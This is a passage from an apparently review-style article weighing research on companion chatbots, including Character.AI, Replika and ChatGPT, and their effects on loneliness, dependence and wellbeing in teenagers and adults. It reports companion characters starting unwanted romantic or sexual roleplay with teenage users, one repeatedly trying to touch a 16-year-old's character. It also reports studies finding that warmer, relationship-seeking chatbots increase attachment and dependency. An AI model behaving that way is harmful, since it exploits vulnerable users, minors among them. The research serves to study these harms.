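Namvarpour and colleagues analysed the struggle using a six-part model of behavioural addiction. In this model, an addictive activity dominates a person's life (salience), changes their mood, takes more and more time to satisfy them (tolerance), causes distress when it stops (withdrawal), conflicts with other things they value, and draws them back after they quit (relapse).

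Conflict was the most common theme in the posts. Sixty posts, or 19%, expressed frustration with the writer's own use, and 40 described putting Character.AI ahead of everything else. Some teenagers had stopped drawing or writing, and one had skipped classes to chat. Another reported 89 hours of screen time in one week. Attachment to characters, which the researchers counted under salience, appeared in 43 posts. Fifteen posts described relapse, often by teenagers who repeatedly deleted the app and reinstalled it when they felt low.

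The evidence for some other components of addiction is thin. Only five posts described needing more time or deeper involvement to stay satisfied. The most common sign of withdrawal, in 22 posts, was being upset by updates to the app, but people also complain about updates to software they aren't addicted to. The posts clearly show that some teenagers want to stop and can't. It is less clear whether "addiction" is the right word, because the researchers searched for that language and then sorted the results with an addiction model. One teenager asked whether spending a lot of time on the site was actually bad if it brought them joy. The researchers consider heavy use a problem only when it causes distress or disrupts the rest of someone's life.

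Teenagers most often wanted to quit because they realized the habit was harming them, a reason given in 40 posts. One had spent a whole summer talking to AI instead of getting closer to a real romantic relationship. Another didn't want to look back on being 17 and remember only chats. Teenagers also wanted to quit because they were embarrassed and couldn't imagine telling future friends about the conversations. In 36 posts, teenagers asked other forum users how to stop.

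Others drifted away without much effort. In 18 posts, use fell after the writer made friends, found a partner or became busy with other things. One saw no reason to roleplay with a bot after getting a boyfriend. About as many left because they found the app too censored. For those who drifted away, the companion seems to have met a need that other people or activities later met better. But 24 posts described use damaging friendships or deepening isolation. One teenager stopped answering the friend who had introduced them to the app, and still regretted it. Both patterns occur even among people who worry about their use.

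### Comfort, play and identity on Discord

By contrast, only 3% of the 13- to 17-year-olds who introduced themselves in Character.AI's official Discord community mentioned loneliness, though it is an awkward subject to raise with strangers. Blake and colleagues observed the community from July 2024 to March 2025. They analysed 4,172 introductions, and 148 posts by under-18s in channels for feedback, feature requests and stories about characters. Half of those who introduced themselves gave an age between 13 and 17, and a third gave no age. Among the under-18s, 59% had created at least one character.

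The researchers describe three purposes, which they call restoration, exploration and transformation. Restoration means feeling better. Teenagers had "comfort bots" for exam nerves, periods and break-ups, and one had a therapist character specifically for moving house. The bots were often familiar characters from books or cartoons, and teenagers used them for brief reassurance.

Some users explored by telling stories and testing limits. One imagined soldiers from the game *Call of Duty* opening a bakery, and another developed a plot that ran to three books. Others insulted characters to see how they would reply, or played murderers.

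In transformation, users work on their own identity or experiences. For example, a 14-year-old made a group of "fake friends" who exclude the user, and someone else created a closeted transgender therapist. A single user could have several purposes. One 14-year-old made characters for roleplay, went to them at other times "to rant and vent", and sometimes just caused chaos.

Many of these users moved from one character to another as their interests changed. One user's favourite was from the series *Murder Drones* in November and from a *Cookie Run* game in February. Such attachments are less exclusive than the word "companion" suggests, and losing any one character might matter little to these users. Their hours of use are also hard to interpret, because they spend some of that time writing fiction.

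Teenagers also created cruel or traumatised characters on purpose, sometimes because they wanted a good cry. Blake and colleagues argue that researchers who classify such conversations as harm may be misreading play. They are right that the user's purpose matters, but choosing a sad story doesn't guarantee that it helps. They also say it is unclear when seeking comfort from a character starts to delay help that someone needs.

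This sample probably leans positive, because it consists of enthusiasts in a community run by the company, writing in channels about characters and features, where few people would admit that they couldn't stop using the chatbots. The Reddit searches lean negative, so complaints that appear in both places are more convincing. One such complaint is about unwanted romance. A Discord user described a foster-father character who kept trying to touch their 16-year-old character when she wanted comfort, and others complained of sibling characters who insisted on romance. Some wanted characters who would just offer friendship. Teenagers do seek out romantic and sexual roleplay, but these accounts strongly suggest that they aren't always the ones who start it.

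### What teenagers write in general forums

Another way to reduce the bias is to study forums where teenagers discuss any subject. Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026), in *What Parents Can See*, collected 1,489 posts about companion chatbots, or about using other chatbots for company or support, from two general Reddit forums for teenagers. Some were by casual users and sceptics. The researchers checked a language model's decisions against human ones on a sample, then used the model to sort the posts by subject.

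In these forums, 40% of the posts mentioned a benefit and 31% a risk. The most common benefit was emotional support, at 27%. The most common risk was attachment and dependence, at 19%, followed by loss of human contact at 9% and sexual or otherwise age-inappropriate content at 6%. Posts about dependence evidently don't turn up only because researchers search for the word "addict". But the 19% doesn't measure how many users are dependent, because a post can mention a risk its writer hasn't experienced. The model's labels matched human judges' labels less closely for emotional support than for dependence, so the 27% is rougher.

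Berkane and colleagues compared teenagers' accounts with 139 posts from parenting forums. Parents raised sexual content in 47% of posts and mentioned emotional support as a benefit in only 5%. The researchers suggest that this reflects what parents can see. Explicit messages stand out in a chat log, and parents can notice late-night use without reading the chats, but venting about a friend looks like any other conversation. Parents are also more likely to post after an alarming discovery than after finding nothing wrong. A parent who checks only for sexual content could miss both the comfort a teenager gets from a companion and a growing reliance on it.

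Some teenagers notice that reliance. In Zhu's collection, one asked, "Why does a robot understand me more than my friends and family?" This teenager told the AI everything but kept personal experiences from the people around them. Confiding in a chatbot could leave friends and family understanding even less, because they don't hear about those experiences. It could also be a first step towards telling someone. A single post can't show which happened, and 92% of the people in the earlier Character.AI study posted only once.

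## Studies that follow users over time

Several teams have followed the same people for four months to two years. Most participants were adults, and no team followed a group of only teenagers.

### A survey of Character.AI users

One of these projects started with a single survey of 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*). Of these adults, 237 also donated their chat sessions, 4,664 in total. The paper later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

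Only 11.8% of the participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. But 51% described their relationship with the chatbots in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and 93% of the donors had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship. Some of these conversations were roleplay, where a romance may be just part of the plot.

The researchers measured wellbeing as the average of six ratings, covering life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. People who mainly wanted companionship scored 0.48 lower than other users, after adjusting for age, gender, relationship status, length of use and how intensively they used the app. The researchers call this figure standardised, but the model's starting value of 4.57 suggests it is about half a point on a seven-point scale. The gap was smaller but still clear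 when the researchers identified companionship from people's own descriptions (0.32) or from the donated chats (0.27).

People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were a little more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. Someone whose network was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) smaller was about three percentage points more likely to do so (coefficient -0.03). A small network evidently explains only a little of why people look for company in a chatbot.

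Heavy use by itself went with higher wellbeing, though the intensity score included pride in using chatbots as well as time spent, so it may partly measure how comfortable people are with the habit. Each unit of intensity went with 0.30 more wellbeing among people who didn't use chatbots for companionship. Among companionship users the figure was 0.31 lower, or about zero. This difference explains why Zhang and colleagues report a stronger link between companionship and low wellbeing among intensive users. The coefficients don't show that the heaviest companionship users were the worst off.

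Disclosure is more worrying, because companionship users who confided more had lower wellbeing than those who confided less. This may be partly because people in distress have more distressing things to confide. Of the conversations with a lot of personal disclosure, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. The patterns for intensity and disclosure were clear only when the researchers defined companionship users as people who said companionship was their main purpose, a group of about 133.

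The researchers found no sign that using chatbots for companionship made up for a lack of friends. Having a small network was associated with lower wellbeing to about the same degree whether or not people used chatbots for company. The results for intensive use in general are a little more encouraging. The model implies that each additional unit of intensity was associated with 0.36 more wellbeing among people with small networks, but only 0.14 more among people with large ones. The researchers also see this result as a warning, because it means that having many confidants was associated with a smaller benefit among heavy users. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intense use among people with small networks was associated with poor wellbeing, which is hard to reconcile with these coefficients.

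The same article quotes Diyi Yang, who leads the lab, as saying that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". But the survey asked people only once, and the paper says low wellbeing may lead to companionship use rather than result from it.

### The same kind of users a year later

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem by surveying 1,182 Character.AI users, recruited in the same way, and following up about 12 months later. Of these, 439 answered the second survey, including 108 who had stopped using chatbots.

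Among the 331 continuing users, the number who described their chatbots in companionship terms rose from 173 at the start to 217 a year later. People who had used the app most intensively at the start used it more for companionship later, even after adjustment for their earlier companionship use. Someone who starts using the app for stories may therefore come to use it for companionship, much as Shi and colleagues describe office workers drifting into emotional conversations with ChatGPT.

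The results for wellbeing are much weaker. When the researchers controlled for wellbeing at the start and chatbot use at the end, they found no clear direct link between intensity of use at the start and later wellbeing. The coefficient was -0.03, which could easily be due to chance. For intensity at the end, it was -0.08. So if earlier use did any harm, it was mainly because people kept using the app, and the evidence linking that later use to lower wellbeing comes from a single questionnaire that measured both.

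### How large is the displacement effect?

Zhang and colleagues went on to test whether companions displace time with other people. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Users who were one standard deviation more engaged with chatbots spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person.
2. Each standard deviation of in-person time went with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing.
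3. Multiplying the two gives -0.17 × 0.14 = -0.024, which the paper rounds to -0.02.

If both links are causal, this is how much wellbeing would fall because of lost time with people. The drop is very small, about 0.03 points on the seven-point scale, where the published scores imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A group's average would fall by that much if one person in five lowered one of their six ratings by a single step. An average user who became one standard deviation more engaged would move from the 50th percentile of wellbeing to about the 49th.

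A tiny average effect could hide a large effect on a few people who give up most of their social life, and a small effect could build up over several years. The study wasn't designed to detect either. But its main result gives little reason to think that the typical adult user loses much wellbeing this way.

The paper's abstract also says that lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" the link between engagement and wellbeing, but the results don't support this. Adding in-person time to the model changed the coefficient for intensity from -0.08 to -0.06, so in-person time accounts for roughly a quarter of the link. The remainder was no longer statistically significant, but it was still more than twice as large as the displacement effect.

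A bigger problem is that the researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, along with engagement and wellbeing, so the study can't show whether any user's time with people fell. Some users might have turned to a chatbot to fill empty evenings after their friends moved away, which would produce the same -0.17. Low mood could also make people avoid company and use the chatbot more, and the model for in-person time didn't adjust for wellbeing at the start.

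The researchers partly tested this by simulating each person's chatbot use between the two surveys as a weighted average of their earlier and later use. More use was still linked with lower wellbeing, but the link weakened as earlier use was given more weight. We would expect this if people's current mood affects how much they currently chat, although it could also mean that recent use matters more than use a year ago.

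### Who dropped out

The results could also have been distorted because 63% of participants never answered the second survey. Most of this dropout occurred because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website the researchers used to recruit and pay them. But participants who started with higher intensity or wellbeing were also less likely to return. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each additional standard deviation of intensity and about 27% lower for each additional standard deviation of wellbeing.

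Happy, heavy users were therefore the least likely to return, and losing them could make heavy use look more closely linked to unhappiness than it is. The researchers adjusted for this by using what they knew about each person at the start to estimate that person's chance of returning. They couldn't adjust for anything that happened afterwards. Some people may have stopped answering surveys because they became depressed, or because they found a partner and had less free time.

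Dropout also makes it misleading to compare the published averages directly. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 to 4.41 over the year, but the first figure covers all 1,182 people and the second only the 439 who came back, who tended to be less happy to begin with. This difference could explain some or all of the fall.

### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot?

When researchers survey the same people more than twice, they can test both whether loneliness predicts later chatbot use and whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Half lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness,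 study finds*). Each of the four surveys asked about the previous four months. In any one period, between 26% and 30% of people had used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on a life decision as well as regular conversation or companionship.

Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. One was a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt. The other was a broader measure of how socially connected they felt in general. The results were:

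| | Single question on isolation | Broader measure of connection |
|---|---|---|
| Did feeling lonely predict more social chatbot use later? | Yes | Yes |
| Did more social chatbot use predict feeling lonelier later? | Yes | No significant link |

Lonely people therefore seem to turn to chatbots whichever measure we use, but the evidence that chatbots then make them lonelier depends on the measure. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn argues that a sense of connection is a fairly stable part of how people see themselves, so she would expect a chatbot to affect feelings of isolation first. That is plausible, but a single question also picks up more random variation than a longer scale, and when only one of two measures gives a result, we should take the possibility of a fluke seriously. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses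 were exploratory, meaning that they looked for patterns rather than testing a prediction fixed in advance.

Their result is compatible with people's reports that a chatbot made them feel better. Dunn's earlier experiments found that people feel more positive and connected right after a conversation, but that feeling may not last four months. Dunn also says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help or harm people who are severely lonely.

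### Help and harm in the same students

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) surveyed 1,200 Chinese students aged 17 to 24 three times in one term, about eight weeks apart, and found signs of both benefit and harm. The students used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Doubao and DeepSeek for an average of 38.5 minutes a day. The study focused on how supported they felt rather than how much they used the chatbots, and its questionnaire included statements such as "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for."

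Students who felt more supported by AI at the second survey were less lonely at the third, after adjustment for their earlier loneliness, social anxiety, depression and other factors. The coefficient was -0.166, meaning that one standard deviation more support went with about 0.9 points less loneliness on a scale from 8 to 32. The link between the first and second surveys was much weaker and could have been due to chance.

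Students who felt more supported by AI also became more anxious about talking to people, and anxious students later became lonelier. Hu multiplied these two links to get an indirect effect of 0.038, or about 0.2 points on the loneliness scale. The helpful link was several times larger, but the two cover different lengths of time, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give a proper net effect. The link with anxiety was more consistent, appearing in both halves of the term.

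One explanation is that students who talk to a patient chatbot get less practice at awkward conversations, but this is a guess because Hu didn't measure how much time they spent with other people. Students who were already becoming anxious may equally have found AI support more appealing.

The benefit also depended on support from people. Among students with strong support from family and friends, feeling supported by AI clearly predicted less loneliness later (-0.287). Among those with weak support, there was almost no link (-0.023). The students who most needed help apparently benefited least from the chatbot, but it didn't measurably harm them.

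These results are probably less certain than they look, because Hu recruited whole classes without recording who was in which class, and classmates tend to resemble each other. The reported depression figures are also odd. The average score was almost the same at the second and third surveys, yet the share of students above the cut-off for moderate symptoms rose from 55% to 73%. Hu also tried a model that separates lasting differences between people from changes within each person, but it did not produce a stable answer.

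### Replika users before and after

Reddit posts let researchers avoid the problems of dropout and poor memory, because people's old posts remain available. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, which included the interviews with adults discussed earlier, also compared what Replika users wrote in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. The researchers call this a quasi-experiment because they couldn't choose who used Replika, but tried to build a comparison group that would work almost as well as a randomly assigned one.

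They first identified 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep". They then collected posts from people in three other groups:

- users of forums about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini
- users of forums about the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant
- people in forums about films and cute animals who hadn't posted about AI

For the last group, the researchers picked artificial start dates that followed the same pattern as the Replika users' dates.

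The researchers next looked for people who had resembled the Replika users before the start date. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each person was to be a Replika user, based on how often they posted, the words they used, and how much of their writing suggested loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress or suicidal thoughts. They then divided people into bands with similar estimates, compared them only within a band, and dropped those without good matches. This left 1,984 Replika users, 5,657 people in the voice-assistant comparison group, and between 5,849 and 6,770 in each of the other comparison groups.

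Finally, they compared how much each group changed. Suppose, as an invented example, that 4% of posts sound lonely in both groups before the start date. If the share then rises to 4.4% among Replika users and falls to 3.9% in the comparison group, the estimated effect is 0.5 percentage points. The real estimates were 0.44 to 0.58 points for loneliness, 0.61 to 1.39 for suicidal language and 1.28 to 1.83 for depressive language. Replika users also wrote more about other people and relationships, so the results weren't uniformly bad.

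Most of the gap in loneliness came from declines in the comparison groups. On the study's measure of change, lonely language rose by 0.03 among Replika users and fell by 0.30 to 0.47 in the other groups. Replika may have stopped its users from recovering as others did, but matching could produce the same pattern. Researchers seeking matches for people who are lonely year after year will tend to pick others who were having an unusually lonely year. Those people would sound less lonely the next year whatever the Replika users did.

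The study also counts a person's first post about Replika as the start of use, though some people had probably used it for months by then. The researchers collected people's entire Reddit histories, so the later year probably includes posts in Replika forums, where loneliness is a common subject. Someone could write more about loneliness without feeling any lonelier. The collection of Replika posts also began in January 2023, a month before Luka removed erotic roleplay, so some of the distress may be about that restriction rather than using the chatbot.

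### Could selection explain all of this?

Selection alone could have produced both the results of Zhang and colleagues' first survey and the displacement result from their second study. A survey of 404 regular companion users by Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes also fits this explanation. In their model, which explained about half of the variation in loneliness, personality and the size of people's social networks mattered, but chatbot use didn't directly predict loneliness.

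Part of the relationship also comes from the user. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 companion users talked to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, they were starting to see it much as they saw their own companions. A lonely person barred from one app might form a similar relationship with a general-purpose chatbot fairly quickly.

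A tendency for people who are already lonely to use chatbots more can't easily explain Folk and Dunn's result for emotional isolation, because more chatbot use came before more isolation. It can't easily explain Hu's results either, since Hu adjusted for students' earlier loneliness and anxiety. The Reddit comparison controls for any difference between the groups that stays the same over time.

A subtler kind of selection could still produce all three. Suppose a teenager falls out with her friends in March, starts talking to Captain Mara in April, and is lonelier in July because the quarrel never ended. A survey in February would record her as happy. Her use of the chatbot would seem to predict her loneliness, even if it had no effect on her loneliness or reduced it a little. Folk and Dunn checked for something like this by asking about major events such as moving house or a break-up. People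 didn't use chatbots more after these events, which makes the explanation less likely. But a list of major events would miss a friendship that gradually weakens.

Of the findings that suggest harm, Folk and Dunn's link between chatbot use and later isolation holds up best, followed by Hu's link between AI support and social anxiety. Both are small or uncertain enough that a better study could overturn them. Hu also found a helpful link, which holds up against the simple objection about as well as the harmful one, so it would be inconsistent to accept only the harmful one. Experiments deal with selection much more directly, by assigning people to conditions at random. Trials by Guingrich and Graziano (2025) and by Fang, Liu and colleagues (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025) found no significant overall effects over three to four weeks.

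### What might differ for teenagers

The average age was 30 in Zhang and colleagues' second study and 40 in Folk and Dunn's. Hu's students averaged 19, and only the youngest were under 18. The Reddit users' ages are unknown.

Companion chatbots could affect teenagers less or more than they affect these adults. Most teenagers see classmates for hours every school day, so a companion can't easily remove all their contact with people. But avoiding practice may do more harm to a teenager who is still learning how to start a conversation or make up after a quarrel. The measure of in-person time that Zhang and colleagues used would be a poor way to find out, because its top answer is "more than 3 hours per day" and it counts time with classmates. A teenager could stop seeing friends outside school altogether and still give the same answer.

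These studies also provide very little evidence about what happens when someone loses a companion chatbot. The closest evidence comes from the 108 people who had stopped using one by Zhang and colleagues' second survey. But they presumably stopped for their own reasons, and the researchers recorded their use as zero without reporting whether they felt better or worse for stopping.

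## Experiments that assign people to use a companion

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people at random to talk to a chatbot or to join a comparison group. People who are lonely, have just lost a friend or live in an unhappy home then end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the chatbot is the likely cause. Random assignment deals with selection, including the kind that statistical adjustment for earlier loneliness can miss.

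Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about differences between the assigned groups. Participants still choose how much to chat, so heavy and light users within a trial may differ in other ways, just as they may in a survey. The result also depends on what the other group does, because a chatbot could look more helpful when compared with sitting alone than with texting a classmate.

### Relief within fifteen minutes

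For *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues recruited 601 adults online and assigned each to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some chatted with "Jessie", a talkative character running on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Others chatted with Jessie but thought she was a person, chatted with another participant, used YouTube, or did nothing. Everyone answered the three-question UCLA loneliness scale before and after. Scores are converted here to points out of 100.

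| Activity | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | -6.8 |
| Chatbot, believed to be human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | -9.9 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | -7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | -3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The drop after talking to the chatbot was about a quarter of a standard deviation, almost the same as after talking to a person. But with about 50 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real difference between the two. The person was also a stranger doing the same paid task, so the result is weak evidence about how a chatbot compares with a friend.

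Some of the other comparisons are weaker than they look. The drop after YouTube narrowly missed statistical significance and might well have reached it in a larger group. Of the people meant to think Jessie was human, the researchers analysed only the 37% who believed it, and people who are easily convinced may differ from the rest. The researchers also excluded 305 people, most for failing a confusing question about the survey, but the main results held when those people were included.

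A later experiment is more convincing because it was much larger and compared chatbots with each other. De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned 1,381 adults to one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4: a caring companion, a general assistant instructed to be formal and avoid emotional replies, or a chatbot that would help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. After 15 minutes, loneliness had fallen by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 points with the assistant, and had hardly changed with the third chatbot.

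The researchers think the companion worked mainly by making people feel heard, meaning understood and answered with attention and respect. On a 100-point scale of feeling heard, the companion scored 71, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. Participants also rated how well each chatbot performed, for example at keeping track of the conversation, but these ratings explained less of the difference in loneliness.

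Feeling heard is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots but didn't randomise whether they felt heard, and they measured feeling heard and loneliness in the same questionnaire. Someone whose mood had lifted for another reason might have rated both more favourably.

Answering questions about loneliness before a chat could also prompt people to report an improvement afterwards. De Freitas and colleagues checked this with 713 more adults, who answered the questions only at the end. Those who used the companion scored 25.6 for loneliness, compared with 36.9 for those who used the limited chatbot, so answering questions beforehand can't explain the whole effect.

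### Does the relief add up?

Feeling better for an hour after each chat may still leave a teenager just as lonely at the end of the month. De Freitas and colleagues extended their experiment to a week, during which companion users spent 15 minutes a day chatting with a version of Jessie that remembered earlier conversations. The control group only answered a short daily questionnaire. All seven days were completed by 314 companion users and 362 people in the control group.

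Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during each day's chat, with the largest drop on the first day. It also declined gradually over the week in both groups, but no faster among companion users. Companion users averaged 36.6 points before their chats, while the control group averaged between 33 and 37 on the three days for which the paper's text gives figures. Companion users therefore seem to have started each day's chat about as lonely as people with no chatbot, felt less lonely afterward, and lost most of the benefit by the next day.

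De Freitas later described the relief as acute rather than durable, because it didn't accumulate from one session to the next. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), also describes "momentary reductions in loneliness after use", whereas the working paper's abstract said only that the companion reduced loneliness over a week.

Three weeks of use gave no clear benefit either. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults recruited in the United States, with an average age of 34, to use Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent in screenshots as proof and completed their task on an average of 6.6 days a week. The 78 Replika users and 77 word-game players who finished didn't differ significantly in loneliness, in satisfaction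 with their relationships and social life, or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

A trial of this size would usually detect a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, so a large effect on the average adult, good or bad, is unlikely. It would often miss a smaller effect.

The Replika group did report a stronger desire for company on days 7 and 14, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, but the difference had gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret it as a greater desire to connect with other people, but the questions were only about wanting someone to talk to, support or company, and participants might have had the chatbot in mind. The difference could also be due to chance, because the study measured several outcomes at several times.

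### A chatbot friend or a fellow student

For a lonely person who could realistically meet someone new, the most useful trial may be one that compares a chatbot with human company. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes such a trial with 296 first-semester university students. Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the university, and her colleagues randomly assigned the students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another first-year student, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal.

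Only the students who texted another student were less lonely on day 15 than at the start. Students who used Sam were about as lonely as those who kept a journal. Li likewise concludes in the thesis *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2025) that the chatbot had smaller psychological benefits than the human partner.

The researchers designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in, and its messages contained more empathy than the students' did. But participants expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards a human partner. Li suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they can care for someone else. The results fit this explanation, but the trial didn't test it separately from the other advantages of a human partner. Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a fellow student can also invite someone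 to a study group or a campus event. A third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details when the trial ended.

De Freitas objects that the human pairs met briefly in person before they started texting, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The first objection is a serious problem for the claim that texting a stranger is enough, because even a short meeting might build trust and make a later friendship seem possible. It matters less for a school that wants to help lonely students, since it could easily arrange such meetings.

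Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, which left little room for improvement. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, suggests that companions could be more valuable to people with fewer opportunities to socialise. The trial gives no sign that Sam made students lonelier, and those who chatted with it were in a less negative mood afterwards than those who wrote in a journal.

De Freitas describes a longer, six-week trial with more encouraging results. College students with access to a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely, and felt more connected to their university, than students who got no intervention. A chatbot built to support wellbeing may work better than one built only for company. But a benefit is also easier to find when the comparison is with no intervention, because attention from researchers, a new routine and the expectation of feeling better all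 add to the chatbot's apparent effect.

### Habit, dependence and a growing preference for AI

Guingrich and Graziano expected Replika to be no more habit-forming than word games, and found it to be less so. Four weeks after the trial, 40 of 65 word-game players (62%) said they had continued after it ended, compared with 14 of 65 Replika users (22%). At that point, 26 people were still playing the games and six were still using Replika.

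This is good evidence that most people who try Replika because a researcher asks them to don't form a habit of using it. It's weaker evidence about emotional dependence, which is different from habit. Someone might play Wordle every morning for years and hardly mind losing it. People who choose Replika because they want a confidant may also respond very differently.

Guingrich and Graziano looked at whether the chatbot affected some people more strongly than others. Participants who wanted more company at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships. The researchers see this as a possible concern, but the people who saw Replika as most humanlike generally said it had helped their relationships. Their scores on the separate measure of social health weren't clearly different from other participants' scores. The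 31 users with the most signs of vulnerability, such as loneliness or low self-esteem, reported no greater effects than the others, although the group could be too small to reveal an important difference.

Guingrich and Graziano summarise a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues in which 89 people used a chatbot for social and emotional conversation and 60 used AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. They also reported enjoying time with other people more as the weeks went on.

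In the largest trial of ordinary ChatGPT use, Fang and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT asked 981 adults to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a type of topic (personal, non-personal or open-ended) and a way of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice). Across all groups, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell very slightly. Every group used ChatGPT, so those changes might have happened without it. The trial also did not randomly assign how much people used ChatGPT, although it is often cited as evidence that heavy use causes loneliness.

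People who spent longer with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and showed more signs of emotional dependence. These associations were small, with coefficients of 0.06 or less in either direction. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, so time spent was not randomised. In AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, Cathy Fang said that follow-up research would need to establish whether lonely people use ChatGPT more or heavy use makes people lonelier. The article also reports that voice users were less lonely and dependent than text users at low and moderate levels of use, but that this advantage shrank among heavy users. In this comparison too, participants were randomly assigned to voice or text but not to a level of use.

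The same trial produced better evidence about where people want to take their problems. Shi and colleagues report what happened when participants said, at the start and end of the month, whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI:

| Assigned topics | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | -10.3% | +11.6% |
| Open-ended | -5.4% | +9.5% |
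| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

Participants were randomly assigned to talk about personal or non-personal matters, so selection can't easily explain why preferences shifted in the personal group and hardly moved in the other. The shift doesn't show that anyone stopped confiding in friends, since someone who has just learned that ChatGPT can discuss a quarrel sensibly may only have gained another option. But we would expect this kind of change before displacement, and five minutes a day with a general-purpose chatbot was enough to produce it.

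### Making a chatbot warmer or colder

Platforms can also change how a companion behaves without removing it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested such changes in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In their study, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The researchers used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a language model's internal calculations, to make the model seek a relationship more strongly. They tested five versions, from -1, with the full pattern subtracted, to +1, with the full pattern added. The model was cold and formal at -1, unaltered at 0, and very warm at +1, with humour, simulated emotions and claims of personal experience. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or British politics, and to use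 a chatbot with or without access to earlier chats.

At first, people found the warmer versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points, because they had tired a little of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. They found both about equally helpful throughout.

Warmer chatbots did increase attachment. Averaged over the month, people who used them scored 6 points higher on sadness when conversations ended, 10 points higher on feeling understood, and nearly 3 points higher on relying on the chatbot. They were also more interested in having an AI companion in future. Most of these effects peaked at a moderate setting of about +0.5, perhaps because the warmest version was off-putting. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaves like a chatbot set to about +0.3, which is fairly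 close to the peak.

Warmer chatbots didn't improve wellbeing. Their estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of about 0.05 standard deviations either way, and their effect on loneliness and social connection was too small to distinguish from zero. They did put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers suspect that the people who discussed emotional topics missed a benefit rather than being harmed. Their emotional health was about the same as that of another 1,506 people who had used the chatbot only once, while people who had discussed politics for a month had slightly better emotional health than that group. The researchers didn't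 randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants became sadder about ending conversations while liking the chatbot less, a pattern they called a signal of dependency. They estimate that one extra person would show it for every 23 who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm chatbot also discussed emotional topics. "Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. Small random changes in ratings would put some people in the category, and much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot, so the difference between warm and cold chatbots is more informative than the 23%.

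Participants clearly noticed when a chatbot remembered them, but memory made little difference to most outcomes. We would expect a larger effect if a shared past is as important to attachment as Namvarpour and colleagues propose. But four weeks may be too short for a shared past to matter much, and the model in the trial, Llama-3.1-70B, may not have used its memories well. The result also weakens De Freitas's objection that the students' chatbot, Sam, may have lacked memory.

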